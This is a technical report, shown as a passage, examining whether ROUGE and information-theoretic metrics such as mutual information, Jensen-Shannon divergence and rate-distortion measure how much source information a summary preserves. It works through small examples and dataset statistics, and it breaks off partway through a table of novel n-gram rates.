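# Whether ROUGE and similar metrics measure how much source information a summary preserves

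## What ROUGE counts and how it came to stand for content

ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, is a family of measures for scoring summaries by computer. Chin-Yew Lin of the University of Southern California released it in 2004, and researchers in automatic summarisation have reported it ever since. A ROUGE score counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with another text, usually a summary of the same material written by a person. Because a summary is meant to keep the content of a longer text, many people read its ROUGE score as a measure of how much content it kept. But does a summary with a higher ROUGE score keep more of the source?

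"Kept more" can mean three things. A summary might preserve a lot of information, so that a reader could recover much of the source from it. It might preserve the important part and drop nearly everything else. Or it might be faithful, meaning that the source supports every statement in it. A summary can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a summary of a murder trial might describe the seating plan and the weather in exact detail but omit the verdict. It would preserve a fair amount of information, all of it true, and still be useless. If it included the verdict but got it wrong, it would address the important matter and be false.

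In this report, the source is the document or set of documents being summarised. The reference is a summary, usually written by a person, that serves as the model answer. The summariser is the system whose output is being tested. Extractive summaries copy sentences or phrases from the source, while abstractive summaries reword it.

### The arithmetic

ROUGE-N compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words: single words for ROUGE-1, adjacent pairs for ROUGE-2. Suppose the summary contains s n-grams, the reference contains r, and M of them match. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as it occurs in both texts, so if "the" appears twice in the reference and five times in the summary, that makes two matches. Then:

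- recall = M / r
- precision = M / s
- F1 = 2M / (s + r), the harmonic mean of recall and precision

ROUGE-L replaces the n-grams with the longest common subsequence. This is the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. If it has L words, recall is L divided by the number of words in the reference, precision is L divided by the number of words in the summary, and F1 combines them as before. Lin's package also includes ROUGE-S, which counts pairs of words that appear in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and ROUGE-SU, which also counts single words.

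Suppose the reference is "The council approved the bridge on Monday" and one summariser writes "The council rejected the bridge on Monday". Six of the seven words match, so ROUGE-1 recall, precision and F1 are all 6/7, about 0.86. Each sentence has six pairs of adjacent words, and the two pairs containing the verb differ, so ROUGE-2 is 4/6. The longest common subsequence is "the council the bridge on Monday", so ROUGE-L is also 6/7. A second summariser writes "City leaders gave the crossing final consent". This shares only the word "the" with the reference, so ROUGE-1 F1 and ROUGE-L are both 1/7 and ROUGE-2 is 0.

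The second sentence omits the day but gets the decision right, while the first reverses the decision and scores six times as high. The usual adjustments don't help. If we remove function words such as "the" and "on" before counting, the first sentence matches three of the reference's four remaining words and the second matches none. Stemming, which strips endings so that "approved" would match "approves", doesn't change either score.

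This made-up pair of sentences shows that nothing in the ROUGE formula depends on what the words mean. It doesn't show how often real summarisers produce such cases, or whether they average out over thousands of summaries. ROUGE scores reflect content only insofar as word overlap tends to go with content in the texts being scored, and whether it does is an empirical question.

### What Lin set out to replace

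Lin developed ROUGE as a faster substitute for the human assessors who judged summaries at the Document Understanding Conference (DUC). In this yearly competition, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave every team the same news documents to summarise. The organisers ran a pilot in 2000 and, according to *DUC in context*, held the first major evaluation in autumn 2001. In *Looking for a Few Good Metrics*, Lin (2004) estimated that even a simple manual evaluation would take more than 3,000 hours. Machine translation researchers had recently addressed the same problem with BLEU, which scores a translation by the n-grams it shares with human translations. Lin and his colleague Eduard Hovy had shown that the approach also worked for summaries.

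The DUC procedure supplied the standard that ROUGE had to match. NIST's assessors wrote reference summaries, then went through each reference unit by unit (a unit is a sentence or clause). For each unit, they marked the parts of the system's summary that shared content with it and judged how much of the unit those parts expressed, from none to all. The coverage score is the share of reference units with a match, scaled by how complete the matches were.

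Lin computed the Pearson correlation between systems' average ROUGE scores and their average coverage scores. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means no linear relation. For 100-word summaries of single documents, with one reference each, the correlation for ROUGE-1 was 0.76 on the 2001 data and 0.98 on the 2002 data; for ROUGE-2 it was 0.84 and 0.99. On the ten-word summaries of 2003, it was 0.96 for ROUGE-1 but only 0.75 for ROUGE-2.

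Those are good numbers, especially since Lin and Hovy had found that assessors judging the same pair of texts more than once agreed with themselves only about 82% of the time on single-document summaries. But the assessors scored how much of the reference summary a system had reproduced, even though they had read the source documents to write their own summaries. The DUC results therefore support the claim that ROUGE tracks content overlap with a reference, on average, for the systems of 2001 to 2003. Extending that claim to the source requires assuming that the reference is a good stand-in for it, which Lin's experiment did not test.

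Lin also designed ROUGE to use several references. People who summarise the same text choose different things, so DUC provided three references per item in 2001, two in 2002 and four in 2003 and 2004. Van Halteren and Teufel, whose work Lin discusses, had collected fifty summaries of a single text and found that any two random summaries were very different, although a stable consensus emerged from a large enough pool. The original ROUGE-N adds up matches over all the references and divides by the total number of n-grams in them. A phrase that three people included therefore counts three times as much as a phrase that one person included, so the score includes a rough estimate of salience.

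With one reference, the score measures resemblance to one person's choices and wording, so it no longer provides that estimate. Extra references made little difference to Lin's correlations, however. On the 2001 data, ROUGE-1's correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.80 with three references, and on the 2002 data a second reference changed nothing. But those correlations used averages over many documents, where the quirks of individual references can cancel out. *References Matter* (2025), a study of how the choice of reference affects scores, explains that even when several references exist, many researchers now score a summary against each one separately and take the highest or mean score.

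### Ranking summarisers and ranking summaries

Lin's correlations compare averages, which matters a great deal. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) describes two standard ways to test whether a metric agrees with human judgement when J summarisers have each summarised the same n documents.

- Summary-level correlation: for each document, correlate the metric's J scores with the J human scores, then average the n correlations.
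- System-level correlation: average each summariser's scores over all n documents first, then calculate one correlation across the J pairs of averages.

Suppose assessors give summarisers A, B and C content scores of 1, 2 and 3 on each of two documents. A metric gives them 31, 35 and 33 on the first document and 32, 30 and 34 on the second. The metric's averages are 31.5, 32.5 and 33.5, which rise in equal steps as the human averages do, so the system-level correlation is 1. Averaging has cancelled the metric's errors on B, which it ranks first on one document and last on the other. The correlation within each document is only 0.5, and so is the summary-level correlation.

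A high system-level correlation therefore justifies saying that one summariser is better than another over the whole test set, but not that one particular summary kept more than another, which is how many readers will take a pair of scores. Even comparisons between systems need care. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, object that the usual calculation includes pairs of systems with very different scores, whereas researchers mostly use ROUGE to separate systems whose scores are close. They also object to averaging the metric over only the few summaries that people judged when scores for the full test set are available.

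The terminology is not quite settled. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) uses "sample-level" for the within-document calculation above and "summary-level" for a single correlation pooled over all summaries of all documents. The pooled correlation can be high simply because some documents are easier than others and both the metric and the assessors give their summaries higher scores.

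### The reading under test

Since 2004, people have come to describe a summary that shares words with the reference as one that "captures the content". In *ROUGE 2.0*, a proposal for improved versions of the measure, Ganesan (2018) writes that a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.30 means that "30% of the content in the reference summary has been captured". This claim is about the reference, not the source, and Ganesan's own example shows that it is too strong.

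Ganesan's reference summary is a thirteen-word phone review saying that the phone is very lightweight and the display is also very bright and clear. One summary reports a lightweight phone and a bright, clear screen in eight words, and its recall is 0.46. Another makes the same points in 46 words, with an aside about a gift to a girlfriend, and its recall is 0.69. If recall were the percentage of content captured, the longer summary would have captured 50% more than the shorter one. But removing function words brings both recalls to 0.80, so the whole difference came from words like "the" and "and". Also counting "screen" as a match for "display" brings both to 1.00. Ganesan concludes that ROUGE needs synonyms and a way to score chosen topics separately, and that these problems affect comparisons between systems on the same task less than they affect absolute scores.

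Recent papers still treat ROUGE as a measure of content. *BioPars* (2025), a paper on a Persian-language biomedical model, describes ROUGE recall as "How much human content is included". *STRUCTSURVEY* (2026) presents a system that writes survey papers automatically. The system's ROUGE precision was statistically indistinguishable from a rival's, and the paper takes this as a sign that the system adds no "extraneous or off-topic content" despite writing more. Precision can't show this, because it measures only the share of a summary's words that also occur in the reference. "The council rejected the bridge on Monday" has a precision of 6/7.

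Differences in length can also distort that comparison. Since recall is M/r and precision is M/s, recall equals precision multiplied by s/r, the length of the summary relative to the reference. If two systems have equal precision, the one that writes more will have proportionally higher recall. *STRUCTSURVEY*'s ROUGE-1 recall rose from 0.419 to 0.448, a relative gain of 7%, which is what 7% more text at the same precision would produce. The paper checks for this effect. Across its surveys, gains in F1 correlated with gains in length at 0.674 for ROUGE-1 and 0.394 for ROUGE-2, and it accepts that length explains part, but not all, of the improvement.

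### Counting against the source

An obvious fix is to drop the reference and use ROUGE to count the overlap between the summary and the source. This compares the summary with the right text. But the score is limited as a measure of how much source information survives, for a reason unrelated to the summary's quality.

Let the source have d words and the summary s words. Each match uses up one word of the summary, so M cannot exceed s, and

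ROUGE-1 recall against the source = M / d ≤ s / d.

A 60-word summary of a 600-word article can have a recall of at most 0.10 against the article. The maximum F1 is only slightly higher, at 2s/(s + d), or 0.18, where s and d are the lengths of the summary and the article. Any 60 consecutive words copied from the article reach the maximum recall, whether they report the verdict or describe the weather. An abstractive summary that conveys the entire story in new words scores lower.

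This is because, by the earlier identity, recall against the source equals precision against the source multiplied by s/d. For a given source and summary length, recall therefore depends only on precision, the share of the summary's words that come from the source. Source recall is thus a measure of length and copying. A score of 0.10 doesn't mean that a tenth of the information survived, since news articles contain repetition and a short text can convey most of what a long one does. Mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the source from seeing the summary, would be closer to a measure of how much information survived.

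### Three datasets

Much of the evidence about ROUGE comes from three collections of English-language news, which differ in ways that affect every score. Sizes and lengths here are approximate.

| Dataset | Size | Source | Reference | Words in source / reference | Ceiling on source recall at reference length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 312,000 articles | One article from CNN or the Daily Mail | The bullet-point highlights that accompany the article, joined into three or four sentences | 780 / 56 | 7% |
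| XSum | 227,000 articles | One BBC article | A single sentence, taken from the top of the article, that says what it is about | 430 / 23 | 5% |
| Multi-News | 56,000 clusters | Two to ten articles on the same event | A summary of several sentences by an editor at the news site Newser | 2,100 / 260 | 12% |

CNN/DailyMail suits extractive summarisers because its highlights often reuse the article's wording. XSum's one-sentence references are heavily reworded and leave out almost everything in the article. Multi-News allows longer summaries, but the articles in a cluster overlap, so a summariser has to choose between versions of a repeated fact. All three datasets normally have one reference per item, unlike the conditions Lin had in mind. The references are also by-products of journalism rather than summaries written by assessors to DUC's instructions, and researchers have complained for years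 about their quality, particularly that of the CNN/DailyMail highlights.

### Still the default

Language models write summaries that people often prefer to the human-written references. In *NLG Evaluation*, a short history of how researchers test computer-written text, Reiter (2026) argues that if we expect the output to be better than the human text, it makes little sense to score it by its similarity to that text. Reiter dates the expectation that summarisation papers would use ROUGE to around 2010, and says the field has since moved towards having language models grade the output.

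ROUGE is still widely used, though. *References Matter* found it in 79% of the summarisation papers it examined from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. BERTScore, which compares words using a language model's numerical representations of them, came second at 44%. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025. Grading by language model rose from under 1% of papers before 2023 to 46% in 2025, but in summarisation ROUGE and BERTScore still dominated the automatic metrics. Researchers seem to be adding the new methods to the old ones. CNN/DailyMail and XSum also remain among the ten most used datasets in those papers.

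Habit also partly influences which variant of ROUGE is used. *Query-Focused Extractive Summarization for Sentiment Explanation* (2025) calls ROUGE the "de-facto standard" but notes that studies recommend different versions of it. The paper uses ROUGE-SU4, which counts single words and pairs with a gap of up to four words. This version was chosen because its scores varied most across trial runs, in the hope that the variation reflected differences in quality.

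Yang and colleagues advise summarisation researchers to report ROUGE "as a coverage baseline", alongside a metric designed for the quality they care about most. Few papers, however, are explicit about what ROUGE is for. Annotators who examined 50 papers found that only 11% of mentions of ROUGE came with a statement of what it was supposed to measure, and the stated qualities included relevance, text reuse, grammar and redundancy.

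## What word overlap and mutual information can each detect in principle

Researchers rarely state what they use ROUGE to measure, so it helps to start with what a measure of retained information would look like. Claude Shannon published one in 1948. His theory treats information as a reduction in uncertainty, so a summary's information about its source is how much less uncertain we are about what the source says after reading the summary.

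### Uncertainty, and how much of it a summary removes

Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, a set of university notes on information theory, begins with single events. Learning that something with probability p has happened gives us log₂(1/p) bits of information. The result of a fair coin toss is worth 1 bit, the winner of a race between eight equally matched horses is worth 3, and news of something certain is worth nothing. Three quantities follow, written here for a source T and a summary S:

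- Entropy, H(T) = Σ p(t) log₂(1/p(t)), is our average uncertainty about the source before we read anything.
- Conditional entropy, H(T|S), is the uncertainty about the source that remains, on average, once we have read the summary.
- Mutual information, I(T;S) = H(T) − H(T|S), is the average reduction.

If the summariser ignores the source, the mutual information is 0. If we can always work out the source exactly from the summary, the mutual information reaches its maximum, H(T), the entropy of the source.

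Mutual information measures how much a summariser reduces uncertainty on average across a population of sources, so it doesn't describe any single summary, which may even increase uncertainty. Suppose a council approves 99% of the bridges that come before it, so we start with only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the next decision. A summariser reports 98 of every 99 approvals plainly, but writes "The council reached a decision" for the remaining approval and for every rejection. Anyone who reads that vague sentence should think rejection as likely as approval, which is a full bit of uncertainty. But only 2% of articles get that sentence, and the other summaries leave no doubt about the decision, so average uncertainty falls from 0.08 bits to 0.02. Scarlett makes the general point that a particular observation can leave us less certain, although observations cannot do so on average.

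Shannon's definitions also put a limit on summaries. Let Q be the answer to some question about the world, such as whether the bridge will open next year. If the summariser works only from the source, then

I(Q;S) ≤ I(Q;T).

By the data-processing inequality, a summary cannot contain more information about a question Q than its source does. Someone who has both the summary and the source is, on average, at least as certain about Q as someone who has only the summary. But the summary adds nothing to the source, because the summariser made it from the source. So someone who has only the source is also, on average, at least as certain about Q as someone who has only the summary.

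The inequality fails if the summariser has information from outside the article. A language model trained on other coverage of the bridge can add a true fact that the article omits, and its summary might then contain more information about Q than the article does. But that fact isn't preserved source information, and it counts against faithfulness.

Rewriting a summary can't add information about the source, but it doesn't have to lose any. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the mutual information doesn't change if every original has its own distinct replacement. A Finnish translation can therefore preserve all the information in an English summary. So can a version that swaps "approved" and "rejected" throughout, even though the swap reverses the meaning.

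### Three summarisers

Suppose there are only two possible sources, equally likely, so identifying the source takes exactly 1 bit of information. One reports that the council approved the bridge on Monday, and the other reports that the council rejected it that day. The reference summaries are "The council approved the bridge on Monday" and "The council rejected the bridge on Monday".

| Summariser | What it writes | Average ROUGE-1 F1 | Mutual information | Summaries that are true |
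|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always "The council approved the bridge on Monday" | 0.93 | 0 bits | Half |
| B | The seven-word sentence with the wrong verdict | 0.86 | 1 bit | None |
| C | "Leaders gave the crossing consent" or "Leaders refused the crossing consent", whichever is true | 0.17 | 1 bit | All |

Summariser A scores 1 in half the cases and 6/7 in the other half, for an average of 0.93. But A always writes the same sentence, so reading it doesn't reduce our uncertainty about the verdict. B always scores 6/7. C's sentences share only "the" with the references, so their F1 is 2 × 1/(5 + 7), or 0.17.

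ROUGE can therefore be very high for a summariser that conveys nothing about its source and very low for one that conveys everything. Mutual information corrects the score for A but not for B. B's output is always false, but anyone who knows that B reverses the verdict can recover the truth. Mutual information measures what the best possible decoder could recover, whereas ordinary readers of news summaries would take B's output literally and be wrong every time.

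Suppose also that the summariser writes the seven-word sentence but gets the verdict wrong at random, with probability δ. Its average ROUGE-1 is then 1 − δ/7. Its mutual information is 1 − H₂(δ), where H₂(δ) is the entropy of an event with probability δ, by a formula that Scarlett derives for a bit with random flips. An error rate of 10% lowers ROUGE-1 only from 1 to 0.99, but nearly halves the mutual information, from 1 bit to 0.53. At 50%, ROUGE-1 is 0.93 and the mutual information is 0. Above 50%, the mutual information rises again, reaching 1 bit for a summariser that always gets the verdict wrong.

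The example is an unfavourable case for ROUGE because the two sources differ in a single word. Six of the seven words in each reference are the same for both articles, so a summary can get most of its score by matching words that don't help identify the article. If the council might have been deciding on a bridge or a school, with approval and rejection still equally likely, there would be 2 bits to learn. A summariser that named the right project but always wrote "approved" would convey one of them, and its ROUGE-1 would still be 0.93. In a large and varied collection of news, the words that a summary shares with its reference do a lot to identify the article, so word overlap and mutual information could easily rise together. The example proves that the two can diverge, but we can't use it to estimate how often they do.

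### Why more bits do not make a better summary

Scarlett defines information "without any regard to significance or importance", since only the probability counts. Suppose the article about the council also reports which of eight equally likely councillors spoke first. A summary that gives only the speaker's name conveys 3 bits, while one that gives only the verdict conveys 1.

Real articles contain far more information than their summaries. Scarlett puts the information content of English at about 1.34 bits per letter. At six characters a word, counting spaces, a 780-word CNN/DailyMail article holds about 6,300 bits and a 56-word summary about 450. The mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the summary, so even a superb summary of ordinary density can keep only about 7% of the article's bits. The ceiling on ROUGE recall against the source is also about 7%, the ratio of the two lengths.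 Much of the other 93% is presumably phrasing and minor detail that readers don't want in a summary. A good summariser therefore has to choose what to keep, and it can't make that choice from bit counts alone.

Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, tried to put the choice into the mathematics. The theory supposes that texts consist of "semantic units", or atomic pieces of information, and describes a text by the share that each unit u has in it. Let p_S(u) be the share in the summary and p_T(u) the share in the source. A third distribution, p_K(u), represents the reader's background knowledge, with high values for familiar units. Peyrard then defines:

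- Redundancy: Red(S) = −H(S), leaving out a constant. It is lowest when the summary spreads itself evenly over many units.
- Relevance: Rel(S,T) = Σ p_S(u) log p_T(u). It is high when the summary uses units that are frequent in the source.
- Informativeness: Inf(S,K) = −Σ p_S(u) log p_K(u). It is high when the summary uses units that the reader doesn't know.

To combine them, Peyrard asks what share each unit ought to have in an ideal summary. If two units are equally common in the source, the less familiar one should get more. If they are equally familiar, the one more common in the source should get more. Adding the requirements that information be additive and that the shares sum to 1, Peyrard derives

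p*(u) = (1/C) · p_T(u)^α / p_K(u)^β,

where α and β set the weight of relevance and informativeness and C makes the shares sum to 1. A summary's score is the negative of its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from this target. KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(u) log(P(u)/Q(u)) is a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions, and it is 0 when they are the same. Written out, the score is

θ = −Red(S) + α·Rel(S,T) + β·Inf(S,K) − log C.

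Suppose 0.4 of an article's content is about the council's decision, 0.2 is about the cost and 0.4 is about the river that divides the town. For a local reader's knowledge, the shares are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With α and β both 1, dividing the first set by the second gives 4, 2 and 0.5, which rescale to target shares of 0.62, 0.31 and 0.08. The decision and the river are equally prominent in the article, but the decision should get eight times as much of the summary. A visitor who had never heard of the river would need a different summary. Peyrard treats "update" summaries in the same way. If the reader has already seen an earlier batch of articles, those articles become K, and repeating their content is worth little, however prominent it is in the new batch.

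The theory also implies that a single reference can be a poor standard for scoring summaries. There are few good summaries when p* puts most of its weight on a few units, but when many units are about equally important, many different summaries are equally good, and the reference is only one person's choice among them.

Even if we accept the semantic units, though, Peyrard's quantities don't measure how much of the source survived. Informativeness is an average per unit, so leaving out familiar material raises it. In the bridge example, a summary containing only the decision has an informativeness of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. The source's "potential information", which is Peyrard's term for its average surprise to the reader, is only 2.1 bits. This contradicts Peyrard's statement that a summary can't extract more than the potential information. A high θ suggests that the summary's proportions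 are right, which is a matter of salience.

Testing the theory required countable units, so Peyrard used words in place of semantic units. The data came from the 2008 and 2009 Text Analysis Conferences (TAC), successors to DUC. Peyrard compared θ with pyramid scores, for which annotators mark content units in four reference summaries and give more weight to units that more references share. θ had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with pyramid scores of 0.294 for ordinary summaries and 0.211 for update summaries, higher than relevance alone (0.212 and 0.192) or informativeness alone (0.091 and 0.086). But a τ of 0.294 means that, ignoring ties, θ puts only about 65% of summary pairs in the same order as the pyramid scores, compared with 50% for guessing.

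It is hard to say how much of that weakness comes from the theory. Peyrard concedes that words and n-grams are surface forms, not semantic units, and that the choice of K, the background knowledge, was rather arbitrary. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) object that statistics of this kind largely ignore meaning and context. *KLearn* (2020), a follow-up, instead infers K from the choices that human summarisers make. That seems sensible, since nobody can observe p_K directly, but it makes human summaries the standard again.

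### Information theory applied to word counts

Researchers had been scoring summaries with information-theoretic formulas long before Peyrard's paper. Two years after releasing ROUGE, its inventor worked on an alternative. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2006), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Evaluation of Summaries*, treated each text as a bag of words, kept only the relative frequencies and compared the summary's frequencies with those of the references. Their best measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two word distributions and M is the average of them, then

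JS(P,Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two texts' word frequencies is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 bit when the texts have no words in common. Unlike the KL divergence, it stays finite when a word occurs in only one of the texts.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is itself a mutual information. If you pick one of the two texts by tossing a coin and then draw a word from it at random, the divergence is the average number of bits the word gives you about which text it came from. It therefore measures how distinguishable the two vocabularies are, not how much of the source can be recovered from the summary.

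As with ROUGE, the false bridge sentence scores closer to the reference than the true paraphrase does. The divergence between "The council approved the bridge on Monday" and the false version with "rejected" is 1/7, or 0.14 bits, while the divergence between the same reference and the true paraphrase "Leaders gave the crossing consent" is 0.76 bits. Excluding common words, as Lin and colleagues did, makes the figures 0.25 and 1. Word order doesn't affect the divergence, so it is 0 between "The builder sued the bank" and "The bank sued the builder".

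Still, the measure did well by the standards of the time. On the 100-word summaries of DUC 2002, Lin and colleagues correlated systems' average scores with the assessors' coverage scores. For single documents, the Jensen-Shannon measure reached 0.97, just below ROUGE at 0.99 or more. For groups of documents, a version using word pairs reached 0.96, while the best version of ROUGE reached 0.92. With about a dozen systems in each comparison, gaps of this size don't mean much. The choice of formula mattered more, since a smoothed KL divergence on the same single-document word counts reached only 0.61. Like Lin's earlier experiments, this one didn't test whether the summaries preserved the source's information.

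Louis and Nenkova (2013), in *Automatically Assessing Machine Summary Content Without a Gold Standard*, computed the divergence between each summary and its source, a set of ten news articles, without using a reference summary. Across 58 systems at TAC 2008, those with lower average divergence tended to have higher average pyramid scores, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Using four human references, ROUGE-1 reached 0.86 and ROUGE-2 reached 0.91.

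That is surprisingly good for a measure with no human input, and much better than the arithmetic of ROUGE recall against the source would suggest. This is probably because the divergence compares proportions, and even a 100-word summary can concentrate on what the ten articles mention most. When ten reporters cover one event, they repeat the main facts, so frequency is a decent guide to importance.

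It fails as a guide when the source doesn't repeat what matters. Louis and Nenkova expected trouble with collections of differing opinions, and they cite follow-up work in which the measure did poorly on opinion and biographical material. On the TAC 2009 data, its correlation dropped to 0.74, against 0.92 for ROUGE-SU4. It was weaker still within individual document sets, correlating significantly with pyramid scores for 35 of the 48 sets from 2008, whereas ROUGE-2 did so for all 48. They conclude that the measure is useful for averages over many sources but not for judging the summaries of one. Its success is evidence about salience in repetitive news, not about factual accuracy, since a summary can have the right words in the right proportions and still get the facts wrong.

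### Rate and distortion

Mutual information has no term for length or for whether the summary misleads. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of Shannon's theory that covers lossy compression such as JPEG images, deals with both. It gives the shortest possible description for a given amount of tolerated error. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (Arda and Yener, 2025) adapts the theory to summaries. People view a JPEG as a picture that a computer rebuilds from the compressed file, but they read a summary directly, so Arda and Yener measure the error between the summary and the source, with no reconstruction in between.

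Their framework has three parts:

- The rate R is the smallest number such that the summaries are never longer than R times the texts.
- The distortion function d(s,t) gives a number, 0 or more, for how badly summary s represents text t. D is its average.
- The summariser rate-distortion function, R_S(D), is the minimum of I(S;T | ℓ(T)) / L̄ over all summarisers whose average distortion is at most D. Here ℓ(T) is the length of the text and L̄ is the average length. The vertical bar means that the mutual information is conditional on length, so it covers only what the summary reveals beyond how long the text is.

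Arda and Yener prove that no summariser with average distortion D can have a rate below R_S(D) if the lengths of the texts determine the length of the summaries. There are only 26^m strings of length m in an alphabet of 26 letters, so m letters of summary can carry at most m letters' worth of information. The summary must therefore have enough letters to carry the information about the text that a distortion of D requires. If summarisers may write less than their limit, the bound is looser by 1/(nL̄), where n is the number of texts they summarise together.

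Arda and Yener illustrate this with an alphabet of 0 and 1. The text is 0000, 0001, 0011 or 0111, each equally likely, and the permitted summaries are 0, 1, 00 and 111. They choose the distortions as follows.

| Summary | Text 0000 | Text 0001 | Text 0011 | Text 0111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 00 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A summariser limited to one symbol has a rate of 0.25. Its best policy is to write 0 for 0000 and 1 for everything else, which gives distortions of 0, 0, 1 and 2, an average of 0.75. With two symbols it can also write 00 for the last two texts, and the average distortion falls to 0.25. With three it can give each text its own summary, and the distortion is 0. The three (distortion, rate) pairs are (0.75, 0.25), (0.25, 0.5) and (0, 0.75).

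All three lie above the theoretical bound. At zero distortion, for instance, the summary has to identify which of four texts it came from. That takes 2 bits, or half a bit per symbol of text, so R_S(0) is 0.5, while the actual summariser needs 0.75. At the other end, a summariser that always writes 0 conveys nothing, like summariser A. Its average distortion is 1.5, and the bound at that distortion is 0.

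For real text, nobody can compute the function directly. It requires the probability of every possible article and the distortion of every possible summary. Arda and Yener point out that with a vocabulary of about 100,000 there are 10^50 strings of just ten words, whereas CNN/DailyMail has about 300,000 articles. They get round this with two assumptions. They turn each article into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers from a language model, and assume that the embeddings follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. They also take the distortion to be the squared distance between the embedding of the summary and that of the article. The function then has an exact solution:

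R_S(D) = (1/L̄) Σ_l p(l) Σ_i ½ log(λ_{l,i} / D_{l,i}).

For texts of length l, λ_{l,i} is the variance of the embeddings along their i-th independent direction. D_{l,i} is the distortion allowed in that direction. It equals the smaller of λ_{l,i} and a common level c, which is set so that the average total distortion is D. Directions in which the variance across articles is below c therefore add nothing to the rate, and a summary can ignore them. In effect, content is treated as important to the extent that it moves an embedding.

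Arda and Yener plotted the resulting curve for the CNN/DailyMail test articles alongside three summarisers. The two trained on CNN/DailyMail performed about equally well, and the one trained on XSum did worse. Arda and Yener take this as confirmation that squared distance is a reliable measure of distortion, but one model doing badly on a dataset it wasn't trained for is weak evidence for that. The curve also goes to infinity as distortion approaches zero, even though returning the article unchanged achieves zero distortion at a rate of 1. Arda and Yener acknowledge that the curve is therefore not a lower bound near zero distortion. It also changes with the choice of embedding, which a true limit on summarisers would not do. Averaging the vectors of all the words in an article gave embeddings with little variance and hence a lower curve, so they used a single summary vector from the model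 instead.

### Choosing the distortion

The theorem holds for any distortion function, so it can't determine what makes a summary good. Arda and Yener's candidates for this function include ROUGE, scores from language models, and information-theoretic scores such as COSMIC, which is based on bounds relating mutual information to the error rate of a classifier that reads the summary. They note that researchers judge all of these by correlation with human ratings. Anyone using the framework must therefore already have a way to measure how badly a summary represents its source, which was the original problem.

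The ranking of the three bridge summarisers depends on how distortion is defined. If it is 1 minus ROUGE-1, summariser A has a distortion of 0.07, B has 0.14 and C has 0.83, so C is by far the worst. If it is 1 for a false verdict and 0 for a true one, A has 0.5, B has 1 and C has 0. This second definition separates B from C, which mutual information alone could not do because both convey 1 bit. It also gives B twice the distortion of A, even though A conveys no information. But it works only because we wrote down in advance which statements were false.

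Other researchers measure distortion differently. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) studies one language model that compresses a text for another. The distortion is the second model's error rate on its task, and the rate is bits of mutual information per token of summary rather than a length. In *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory*, Claypoole, Gong and colleagues (2025) measure distortion as the share of questions answerable from the source that the summary doesn't help to answer. They also define the "mutual information" between two documents as the number of non-overlapping question-and-answer pairs the documents share. Unlike Shannon's mutual information, this count doesn't involve probabilities.

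Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, develop the question-based version. A language model arranges the source's content in levels, from main points down to details, and writes questions for each level. The distortion is the number of questions the summary leaves unanswered. The ideal rate for answering k questions at one level is the total number of words in the k shortest statements that answer questions at that level, so the ideal summary starts with the shortest statements in each level. The method accounts for importance only through the levels, whose relative weights depend on the task.

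Gong and colleagues asked models for summaries of increasing length, and distortion didn't always fall. Some of GPT-4.1-mini's longer summaries left more questions unanswered than its shorter ones. Adding only true statements to a summary can't reduce what an ideal reader could recover from it. But the reader here was another language model, and they suggest that inconsistent or invented statements in the longer summaries may have interfered with its answers. If so, the distortion curve reflects both lost content and unfaithful statements, and doesn't by itself separate them.

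## What a ROUGE score is made of

ROUGE gives credit only for words that appear in the reference. A summary therefore earns nothing for reporting a central fact that the reference omits, and it can earn credit for repeating a claim in the reference that isn't in the source. How well a score reflects the source depends on what the references contain and which of their words the summaries match. Researchers have checked references against their sources and broken scores down word by word.

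### How closely references follow the source

Bommasani and Cardie (2020), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Summarization Datasets*, measured compression in ten collections. On average, a CNN/DailyMail reference is 9% as long as its article, and an XSum reference 10%. These figures are higher than the ratios of average lengths given earlier because they are averages of each article's ratio, and short articles tend to have high ratios.

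To measure copying, researchers look for runs of words that the reference shares with the source, taking the longest run they can at each point. If the reference has |S| words and each shared run f has |f| words, then:

- coverage = Σ|f| / |S|, the share of the reference's words that fall in a shared run
- density = Σ|f|² / |S|, the average length of the run that each word belongs to

Suppose the reference is "The council approved the bridge on Monday". If the article contains that exact sentence, coverage is 1 and density is 7. If the article has "the council approved" in one place and "the bridge on Monday" in another, coverage is still 1 but density falls to (3² + 4²)/7, or about 3.6. Bommasani and Cardie's figures imply coverage of about 0.87 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.65 for XSum. Fabbri, Li and colleagues (2019) plotted both measures for their new dataset, Multi-News, and found a pattern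 similar to CNN/DailyMail's.

Another approach is to count the n-grams in the reference that never occur in the source. Fabbri and colleagues did this for Multi-News and CNN/DailyMail, and Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) did it for XSum in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*

| Dataset | New words | New pairs | New runs of three | New runs of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 19.5% | 56.9% | 74.4% | 82.8% |
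| Multi-News | 17.8% | 57.1% | 75.7% | 82.3% |
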